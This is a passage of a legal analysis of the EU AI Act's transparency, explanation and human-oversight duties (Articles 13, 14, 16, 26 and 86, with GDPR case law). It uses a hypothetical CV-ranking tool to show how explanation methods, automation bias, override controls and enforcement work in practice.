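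Other methods can fail in a more basic way, by giving reasons that did not drive the result. LIME approximates a complex model near one case with a simpler model and explains the simpler model instead, so if the approximation is poor, the explanation is unfaithful to the original model. Schnurr reports that LIME can even give contradictory explanations for the same case, and that developers can manipulate post-hoc explanations. A provider accused of discrimination would have a motive to manipulate them.

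Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on several properties, and the ratings for three of the methods show how uneven their strengths are. One of the three, DiCE, produces counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case that would have received a different result.

| Property | LIME | SHAP | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only factors that influenced the result | 2 | 5 | 5 |
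| Leaves out only irrelevant factors | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resists manipulation | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The scores are judgements drawn from the literature rather than measurements. The three researchers revised first estimates produced by ChatGPT, and they warn that the scores only compare methods and do not prove legal compliance. SHAP's top marks apply to exact values, as in the heart disease example, and even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads more into it than it contains.

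People also read too much into counterfactual explanations, which look easier to understand. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses the loan and suggests she increase the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. The explanation guaranteed approval only for a 32-year-old with exactly $14,000, and she is now 34. A complex model might refuse her at that age, or approve a balance of $14,000 and refuse one of $16,000.

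According to their theorem, a counterfactual supports no reliable conclusion about the model's general behaviour unless it is stable in at least one of two ways. The approval must survive small changes to the suggested case, or the same suggested change must also work for applicants similar to the one refused.

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards to state such limits. For SHAP, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, varies the age of each and draws a band around the resulting changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the SHAP values as roughly the effect of age only if the band is narrow.

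This puts the work of checking an explanation on the provider, which has access to the model, instead of the doctor, who usually does not. But Günther and colleagues designed the cards for data in tables, so the provider of a tool that reads CVs as free text would need a different version.

### What affected persons receive

Under Article 13, none of this information goes to the applicant, patient or borrower. The article gives no rights to affected persons or the public. Affected persons depend on the deployer for information, and the Act gives them two entitlements.

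Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use (European Commission, *Article 26*). For law enforcement, the information rules in the EU's police data protection directive apply instead. Article 26(11) requires no further content in this notice, so a short line in a job advertisement would satisfy its wording. Employers must separately inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

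The other is an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right has several conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from an Annex III system. Systems for critical infrastructure, in point 2 of that annex, do not count.
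- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No exception or restriction in EU or national law applies.
- Other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The third condition is easy to meet because it depends on the person's own view, but the first is strict. Someone whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would normally have no claim under Article 86, because such devices are usually high-risk through Annex I. A rejected job applicant could probably use the right even if a recruiter made the final decision, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated.

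The applicant may learn little. Schnurr stresses that the explanation concerns the system's role, not its output. Simona Demkova, a legal scholar at Leiden University, gives an example in *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* (MediaLaws). An official refuses someone a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-exempt travellers. The official explains that the search led to the refusal and that a person checked the result. Demkova thinks this would most likely satisfy Article 86, although it would give the traveller no basis for a defence.

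That may be too pessimistic. If a score largely determined the decision, the score is one of its main elements, and an explanation that leaves out what the score reflects is hard to call meaningful. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions without insight into the reasons. A court that took the purpose of enabling such challenges seriously would want more than a statement that someone used a system and checked it.

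The starting date of the right to an explanation is also not entirely clear. The unofficial edition's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Even if that date still stands, the right will be of little use before December 2027, because until then deployers need not notify affected persons and providers need not supply the Article 13 information.

### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

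The last condition in Article 86 gives priority to other EU law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that the AI Act's right matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR right, under Articles 15(1)(h) and 22, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Applicants rejected by the ranking tool alone would therefore rely on the GDPR, while Article 86 would ordinarily apply if a recruiter made the decision with the tool's help.

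In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case about automated credit assessment. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the ruling, a person can demand a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, but it cannot comply by sending a formula the person cannot use.

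The ruling also dealt with trade secrets, to which Recital 63 of the GDPR gives some protection. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) recounts that European data protection authorities had already advised that companies may not use the recital to refuse information altogether. The Court confirmed that a blanket refusal is unlawful and ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person receives.

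The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what Article 86 requires. A court could still draw on it, since both rights help people understand decisions about them. It would be odd if a rejected job applicant could learn the principles behind a score when a machine decided alone, but only that the score existed when a recruiter also looked at it.

### When the deployer does not know

The Court's procedure works when the company that owes the explanation has the information, but under the AI Act it often will not. The employer owes the explanation, while the provider knows how the ranking tool works, and the language model's supplier may have withheld details from the provider. Punzi and colleagues describe how gaps in what suppliers disclose make it harder for deployers to oversee the system and ultimately affect the people it assesses.

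Demkova considers it unrealistic to expect deployers to give meaningful explanations without involving the provider. In her ETIAS example, the official cannot determine whether discriminatory profiling produced the result. In Recital 93, the legislators say that deployers know best how they use a system and whom it affects. That knowledge lets an employer describe the system's role in a decision without the provider's help, but not explain to an applicant why the score was low.

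Demkova proposed reading the provider's and deployer's duties together, so that deployers must obtain enough information and can ask developers whether a system may have produced an unlawful result. Her proposal has a firmer legal basis for public authorities, which already have to give reasons for their decisions under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. She also relied on the Advocate General's opinion in the Dun & Bradstreet case, published before the Court's judgment. She thought its approach could oblige a decision-maker to seek explanations from the developer even where trade secrets protect the information. Private employers have no comparable general duty to give reasons, so what they must explain depends largely on how courts read Article 86.

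Trade secrets may be a smaller obstacle to explanation than providers suggest. Schnurr notes that providers can protect them by summarising information, if the summary stays detailed enough for the deployer to draw meaningful conclusions. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that even source code, model weights or raw explanation scores would not give people knowledge they could act on. Information that a rejected applicant can use, such as the fact that a career break lowered their score, reveals far less about the product than its code does.

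An employer that lacks that fact can't pass it on. If Article 13 requires only general documentation, a provider can comply and still leave the employer unable to explain any individual score. An employer that expects requests under Article 86 should therefore have the purchase contract specify what the provider will tell it about a disputed result, and how quickly.

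## What Article 14 requires for human oversight

Article 14 is meant to ensure that a person can notice when a high-risk system goes wrong and intervene. Its five paragraphs set out the general duty, the aim of oversight, the types of measure, the abilities that overseers need, and a stricter rule for remote biometric identification.

### Effective oversight and its aim

In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools". For the invented ranking tool, the main one is the review screen, where a recruiter sees the sorted list and opens applications.

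"Natural persons" excludes companies and software. Griesel and Matschak (2025) point out in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the Commission's 2021 proposal was less clear, because it left some oversight measures to the "user", which could be a company. A second AI system may still help the recruiter check rankings. But Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, that such a system cannot replace the recruiter's own awareness of what the tool is doing.

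The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. That person need not take part in every decision. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that someone who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if they approve every decision. A recruiter who closely examines thirty of 300 rankings and can withdraw any of them may well be a better overseer than one who confirms all 300 without reading them.

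Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament wanted to add the environment to the protected interests, but the negotiators left it out.

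Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and the ranking tool's provider cannot neglect its data and testing just because a recruiter is expected to catch mistakes. Griesel and Matschak consider it unclear whether exceptionally good testing could justify weaker oversight. The expert group behind the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI thought it could, but Griesel and Matschak see little room for this in the Act, since Article 14 covers only high-risk systems.

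### Who designs the oversight

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the ranking tool, the provider built in the switch that turns the ranking off, but left it to the employer to read ten random applications from the lower ranks. The provider could have programmed the screen to pick those ten applications and hold back the final list until the recruiter had opened them. Paragraph 3 lets the provider put the same step in the instructions instead, where a busy employer can more easily ignore it.

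Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asked what the proposal required people to oversee, when, and who was to do it. She found gaps on these points and warned against trusting providers too much to secure the means of oversight. The final text still leaves gaps on these points. Article 14 covers both the system's operation and its individual outputs, but leaves open whether an overseer must look at every output or only a sample. It requires oversight during use, but that could mean before, when or after an output takes effect. A recruiter using the ranking tool might review a list before the rejections go out or a month later. The overseer must be a natural person, but Griesel and Matschak note that the Act does not specify how many overseers a deployer needs or whether it may assign the task to outsiders.

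Griesel and Matschak also give a reason for Enqvist's concern about providers. The deployer's oversight suffers directly if the provider chooses the wrong measures or builds them badly. Yet the Act's risk management rules only require the provider to give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer. Citing Enqvist among others, Griesel and Matschak consider this fairly easy to satisfy and say the provider has no obligation to investigate. The ranking tool's provider could assume, without asking any recruiters, that they all have at least an hour for each vacancy.

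The Commission considered more concrete measures in its 2020 White Paper on AI, such as having a person validate an output before it takes effect or review it afterwards. Article 14 requires neither for high-risk systems in general. Recital 73, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, but only "where appropriate". Such a constraint could stop the ranking tool from sending any rejection letter until a recruiter has opened the application.

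### What changed between 2021 and the final text

The negotiations hardly changed the general duty in paragraph 1, but they did change the list of abilities in paragraph 4. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the opening of the list and point (a) as the Commission proposed them, and Griesel and Matschak trace the other changes.

| Provision | 2021 proposal | Final text |
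|---|---|---|
| (4), opening | Oversight measures "shall enable" overseers to do five things, "as appropriate to the circumstances" | The provider supplies the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" |
| (4)(a), understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| (4)(a), monitoring | Overseers can detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible" | No mention of speed |
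| (4)(c) | Interpretation takes account of the system's characteristics and the available tools | The available tools are only an example of what to take into account |
| (4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure | The procedure must also bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" |
| (5) | Two people verify an identification | Two people verify it "separately", with exceptions |

Most of the changes to paragraph 4 make it easier to comply with. Some were sensible, since no recruiter could "fully" understand a large language model, and Griesel and Matschak accept that complete understanding was hardly feasible for partly autonomous systems.

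The position of the proportionality test matters more. The Parliament wanted to put it in paragraph 1, so that systems would have to allow effective oversight only in proportion to their risks. The negotiators moved it to paragraphs 3 and 4. As a result, the oversight measures may vary with the risk, but paragraph 1 requires systems to allow effective oversight whatever the risk.

*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the proposal, called for Article 14 to acknowledge that people often struggle to assess an algorithm's recommendations, and for empirical tests of whether oversight prevents harm. The final article mentions overreliance in point (4)(b) but does not require such tests.

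### Understanding and monitoring the system

Under point (4)(a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant strengths and limits and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The ranking tool's instructions list the types of applications it handles badly, such as scanned CVs, but the recruiter is more likely to use this information if the review screen also marks those applications.

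Monitoring is harder, because many faults can't be seen in a single case. Suppose an update to the language model lowers the average score of applicants with career breaks from 61 to 48. Each vacancy has only two or three such applicants, and the recruiter sees one vacancy at a time, so none of the lists looks odd. To spot the change, someone needs a display that compares scores across vacancies and over time, and enough time to check it regularly.

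The employer may have formally met this point with a training course and a signed form confirming that the recruiter has read the instructions. The recruiter then knows the tool's limits as they stood on the day of the course. Training can't replace monitoring because, as Griesel and Matschak note, AI systems change over time and are too complex for a user to work out every unusual case in advance in practice.

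### Automation bias and the duty of awareness

Under point (4)(b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias. The provision singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the ranking tool does. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, although overseers may have others. For instance, some people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

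The legislative history does not explain this choice. The Commission's draft already mentioned automation bias. In a more detailed passage, the Parliament referred to experiments in which people came to trust AI more than their own judgement, and called for safety by design and appropriate training. The Act's recitals no longer contain such an explanation. The Parliament also proposed requiring providers to ensure that overseers were specifically told about automation bias or confirmation bias. According to Griesel and Matschak, this requirement survived only in modified form, in the general rule on AI literacy.

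Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may require only awareness of automation bias because researchers are still unsure what causes it in high-risk uses of AI, what reduces it, and how it interacts with other biases. A duty to eliminate it would therefore have been hard to justify. The drawback of this cautious wording is that some of the likely remedies do not work through awareness.

Psychologists link automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, accountability, workload, task difficulty, the social environment and how a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call this an asymmetry, because the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They argue that the deployer's separate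 duty to appoint competent overseers should also cover automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

The ranking tool shows how little the literal duty may achieve. Suppose reading an application properly takes four minutes, so the twenty applications that the instructions require for each vacancy take 80 minutes. If the employer allows 30, the recruiter has 90 seconds for each one. A banner warns that people tend to trust rankings too much. The recruiter agrees with it but follows the ranking anyway because there is no time to do anything else. Giving the recruiter the missing 50 minutes would probably help more than the banner, although it would not make anyone more aware of the bias.

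Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (4)(b) as a duty to display such a notice. They look for better ideas in efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, particularly in the United States. The ideas include prompts at the point of decision, a slower pace, simpler tasks and a record of past decisions that can reveal a pattern. A ranking tool could adopt all of them and also hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion of the applicant.

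Such measures can make recruiters too sceptical. If the screen keeps prompting them to doubt the ranking, they may start to reject good results, and suitable applicants will lose out. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift power to machines. That choice makes some sense as a defence of human autonomy, but it does little for an applicant whom the tool ranked correctly and the recruiter then moved down.

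### Why the awareness duty is hard to enforce

A provider that breaches point (4)(b) risks a substantial fine. Because awareness is a state of mind, the provider can argue that it only had to make awareness possible. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that defence because Article 14 requires effective oversight. In their view, an authority has to assess whether the measures made overseers aware in practice.

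An authority would still have to prove its case, and one bad decision seldom shows automation bias, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. Researchers usually establish the bias through experiments with many decisions, but recreating a company's oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, including the information overseers received and the time stamps in the logs. If the logs show that a recruiter opened twenty applications in four minutes, an expert can conclude that nobody read them properly. It would remain unclear whether the recruiter trusted the ranking or simply had too much work.

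It is also often unclear what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier research on hiring. A provider specifies that the selection rate for a minority group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, because the numbers are so small that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold also does not bind the overseer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law. Courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics.

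Some errors avoid this difficulty. If the tool reads a scanned CV and records no work experience for someone with ten years of it, anyone who opens the file can see the mistake. Authorities would have a better chance of enforcing point (4)(b) for errors like this than for contested judgements about fairness.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant biases. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. Such a standard would not cover systems that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk category, for instance because they only support a human assessment. Overreliance can give such a tool a large influence on the decision, but Article 14(4)(b) does not apply to it because it is not classed as high-risk.

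### Interpreting an output

Article 14(4)(c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools. Score ranges and highlighted passages on the ranking tool's screen can help, provided the recruiter has time to compare the passages with the whole CV.

Interpreting a tool's output correctly sometimes means recognising a fault in the tool. Suppose the screen highlights a two-year gap in an applicant's employment. A recruiter who knows from the instructions that the tool marks people down for career breaks will take the highlight as a reason to doubt the score. A recruiter who has never seen the instructions may take it as a reason to doubt the applicant, in which case the provider's explanation has made the decision worse.

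Griesel and Matschak describe a related problem, "ersatz understanding", in which an explanation makes users believe they understand a decision better than they do. They also ask whether a provider may use outdated interpretation tools, since the wording refers only to "available" tools. They doubt that the legislators intended this, but concede that an old method might qualify if it still produces correct interpretations.

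### Overriding a result and stopping the system

Under Article 14(4)(d), an overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can drag an applicant from rank 31 to rank 5 on the review screen, but also needs enough information to justify the change and a manager who accepts it. If confirming the ranking takes one click, while changing it takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, the recruiter has good reason not to override the tool, even though the screen allows it.

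Wojdyło asks whether point (4)(d) makes the ability to reverse outputs a separate requirement. If it did, the Act would in effect ban high-risk systems whose outputs nobody can undo, including some medical devices and systems that manage infrastructure. He prefers to read the point as offering alternatives, so where people cannot reverse an output, an overseer must be able to decide against using the system before the output takes effect.

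Wojdyło gives the example of a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it suspects of cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so a person has to examine each case before the removal, with enough time to judge it. If an output can be reversed, he would accept a later review, possibly only of the decisions that people challenge.

Rejections by the ranking tool fall between these cases. The employer can reverse a rejection until it hires somebody else. But a rejected applicant rarely knows enough to challenge the result, so reviewing only the complaints would miss most errors. The recruiter therefore needs to see the list before the rejections go out.

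Point (4)(e) concerns the system as a whole. Overseers must be able to intervene in its operation or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Griesel and Matschak illustrate the need for a safe state with a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where an abrupt shutdown could be fatal. The Parliament had wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or reduce performance, but the negotiators dropped it. Griesel and Matschak regret this because some medical tasks require more speed or precision than a person can offer.

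Stopping the ranking tool endangers nobody. The screen then lists the applications in order of arrival. But the recruiter has to read all fifty, which takes 200 minutes at four minutes each, instead of 80. If the employer hasn't planned for the extra time, recruiters will hesitate to use the stop button even when they suspect a fault.

### Is it enough to enable the overseer?

A provider could cover all five points with a manual, a warning banner, highlighted passages, an override control and a stop button, and recruiters might still approve every faulty ranking. Whether that provider has complied depends on how the paragraphs of Article 14 relate to each other. Paragraphs 1 and 2 describe a result, which is effective oversight aimed at preventing or minimising risks. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

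The provider can argue that paragraph 4 defines effective oversight. The provider controls the product, not the recruiter's workload, and "enabled" suggests that it must give people the opportunity to oversee the system, not guarantee that they do so effectively. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) called effective oversight "a rather strong and non-negotiable position" and said that the proposed Article 14 expressed it fairly comprehensively. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, was less confident, because research suggests that people are unreliable overseers who may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

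The text gives the provider's argument only limited support. Paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", so the five abilities are means to the result in paragraph 1. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise treat effectiveness as the legal standard. But paragraph 1 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively. The most plausible reading lies between the two positions. The design fails paragraph 1, whatever controls it includes, if trained recruiters with the full 80 minutes still can't spot the tool's typical errors on the review screen. If they can spot them in 80 minutes but the employer allows only 30, the fault lies mainly with the employer.

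The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" makes little difference to this. Wojdyło takes "proportionate" to mean how intensive a measure must be and "appropriate" to mean how it fits the type of system. He warns against using either word to drop a measure. If a system works too fast for anyone to oversee it, he would rather the provider slowed it down than have the requirement relaxed. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act explains neither term, but they expect the demands to be high, since every system under Article 14 is high-risk.

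Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, offers another reading of "effective" in a 2026 commentary on Article 14, which Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises. She groups the requirements by the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. Points (4)(d) and (e) fit under authority, and points (4)(a) and (c) under comprehension. The five points give the least support to environment. Paragraph 1 mentions interface tools and paragraph 3 the context of use, but none of the five points mentions time, staffing or pressure from managers, which are the conditions that prevent effective oversight by the recruiter with 90 seconds per application.

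Fink warns that public officials may be formally responsible for AI-assisted decisions without having the understanding or the time to influence them. She argues that people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but that they can give affected persons a hearing. A recruiter, for example, would probably learn more from hearing an applicant explain a career break than from trying to judge whether a score of 43 should have been 47. Article 14 does not provide for a conversation with the affected person, because it concerns only the overseer and the system.

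Compliance with Article 14 also does not settle whether a decision counts as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether an automated score had been decisive for the final decision on a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can be automated in this sense even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias. If an employer's recruiters almost always follow the ranking, their decisions might therefore count as solely automated.

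### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The oversight measures must "ensure" this, a stronger word than "enabled" in paragraph 4. For instance, the software could withhold the match from security staff until it has recorded two confirmations.

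The word "separately" is important. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at one in ten. Checkers who work apart may still make the same mistake when two faces look very alike, so the real benefit will usually be smaller than the calculation suggests. A provider can at least hide the first answer from the second checker.

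The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Czech presidency of the Council proposed such an exception for border control during the negotiations, and the final text extends it to the other three areas. Griesel and Matschak already considered the rule's scope small, because the Act permits real-time identification only in narrowly defined cases. The exception could remove the second check where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, though a police force would still need a basis in EU or national law to rely on a single checker.

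## Who must do what, and how the duties are enforced

Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for high-risk systems. Article 16 makes the provider legally responsible for meeting them, and Article 26 gives the deployer duties once the system is in use. If recruiters approve faulty rankings from the hypothetical ranking tool, an authority has to work out which duties the provider or the deployer broke, and sometimes it won't be clear that either broke any.

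### How Article 16 binds the provider

Article 16(a), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to ensure that the system meets all of Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), so the provider is in breach if a review screen fails Article 14. Points (b) to (l) require the provider to organise its work, keep evidence and repair faults. Several of these points refer to other articles for the details, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording.

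| Point | What the provider must do | Example: the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Give its name and address on the system, packaging or documents | The employer knows whom to contact |
| (c) | Run a quality management system | Written procedures for testing the review screen |
| (d) | Keep the documentation for ten years | An authority can check years later why the provider chose ten random applications |
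| (e) | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Scores and changes stored on the provider's servers |
| (f) to (i) | Complete the conformity assessment, declaration, CE marking and registration | The provider assesses its own tool |
| (j) | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to consider non-compliant | A new review screen if recruiters keep missing the same error |
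| (k) | Demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request | Evidence that recruiters can spot errors |
| (l) | Meet EU accessibility rules | A blind recruiter can use the review screen |

Article 17 lists what a provider's quality management system must contain, from design checks and testing procedures to a framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. It does not single out human oversight, so a provider could have a thorough procedure for checking that the override control works but none for checking whether recruiters notice the errors they should override.

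Article 72 is more promising because it requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies with Section 2, including Article 14. Suppose logs from forty employers show that recruiters almost never correct the scores of applicants with scanned CVs, which the tool often misreads. The provider then has reason to doubt its review screen. If it has reason to consider the tool non-compliant, it must act immediately. But Article 72 does not specify how much data deployers have to share. The Commission's guidance on this monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to Annex III systems.

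The logs may also contain little information about the overseer. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. Other high-risk systems must be able to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It is unclear whether this includes how long a recruiter spent on an application.

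Article 16(k) helps an authority that suspects a problem, because the provider has to supply the evidence of conformity. But the Act does not specify what counts as evidence. A provider might send screenshots and a training manual, when the results of a test with recruiters would be far more informative.

### Fines for breaches of Articles 13 and 14

National authorities fine breaches of Articles 13 and 14 through Article 16. Article 99(4), reproduced as amended in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lists obligations whose breach can be fined. It includes providers' obligations under Article 16 and deployers' obligations under Article 26, but not Article 13 or 14. An authority fining the ranking tool's provider for unusable instructions would therefore cite Article 16(a).

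The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, the next size up. A small software company with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. The same limits apply to deployers. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower figure for smaller companies.

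Systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises are an exception. Article 75c, in the official text of the Omnibus, allows the office to fine breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", so it could cite Article 14 directly. This makes little practical difference for providers, since Article 16(a) covers the same failure.

When setting a fine, authorities consider the number of people affected, the damage, any negligence and how far the company cooperated. They also consider how responsible the company was, given the technical and organisational measures it took. An employer with well-documented oversight could cite those measures to argue for a lower fine, even if its recruiters caught none of the system's errors. Each member state decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency with untrained overseers may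 face a smaller fine than a private employer would, or none.

### Who assesses the system before sale

Under Article 43, either the provider or a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, carries out the conformity assessment. Which one does so depends on the type of system and on whether the provider follows harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission can adopt common specifications if harmonised standards are not delivered.

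| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, if there are no such standards or specifications, or the provider does not fully apply them | A notified body |
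| Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

The Omnibus confirmed that adding high-risk AI to an Annex I product does not automatically require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the sector's law lets manufacturers that follow standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided the standards or specifications they apply also cover all the requirements in Section 2. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

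When a provider assesses its own system, it checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. The CE marking on the ranking tool therefore means that the provider has concluded that people can oversee the tool effectively, and no outsider has to agree. The marking doesn't prove that an employer's own oversight works, because the provider carried out the assessment before any of that employer's recruiters used the tool.

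A notified body adds independence, but it too assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can check whether face-recognition software hides the first checker's answer from the second, but it cannot know whether a particular security firm will put two people on the night shift.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence that self-assessed systems regularly have poor oversight would be a strong reason to use this power.

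### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Once the ranking tool is in use, the employer has to meet Article 26. In the European Commission's text, its first seven paragraphs require deployers to:

- take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control the data;
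- monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use where there may be a risk;
- keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them at work.

Article 26 does not limit how many rankings a recruiter may handle in a day or set a minimum time for reviewing one. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures. This freedom can hardly justify a schedule that makes those measures impossible, although an employer could argue that it includes allowing 30 minutes for a review that takes 80.

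The word "support" in paragraph 2 is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring that human overseers have enough time, since a recruiter with 90 seconds per application lacks the support needed to read it. The word is easy to overlook, and VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by a German technology association, lists competence, training and authority but omits support.

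Researchers disagree about how much active work Article 26 requires of deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly include setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe the system passively and suspend its use if risks arise. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the deployer's duty to take organisational measures could include planning what overseers should look for.

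The employer's duties depend largely on the provider's instructions. If these require a recruiter to read ten random applications, Article 26(1) obliges the employer to organise this. If they don't mention a measure, an authority would have to derive it from general words such as "support", which is harder. The Act has no rule on how much time a review should get, but the provider can make up for this by stating in the instructions that a review takes about 80 minutes. An employer that allows 30 would then struggle to claim that it follows the instructions.

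The monitoring duty is also weak because it depends on employers looking for problems. Suppose scores for applicants with career breaks drop sharply after an update. An employer that notices this and has reason to think it puts fundamental rights at risk must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. Its recruiters then have to read every application themselves. An employer that never compares scores may not discover the problem, so it has no reason to suspend the tool. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

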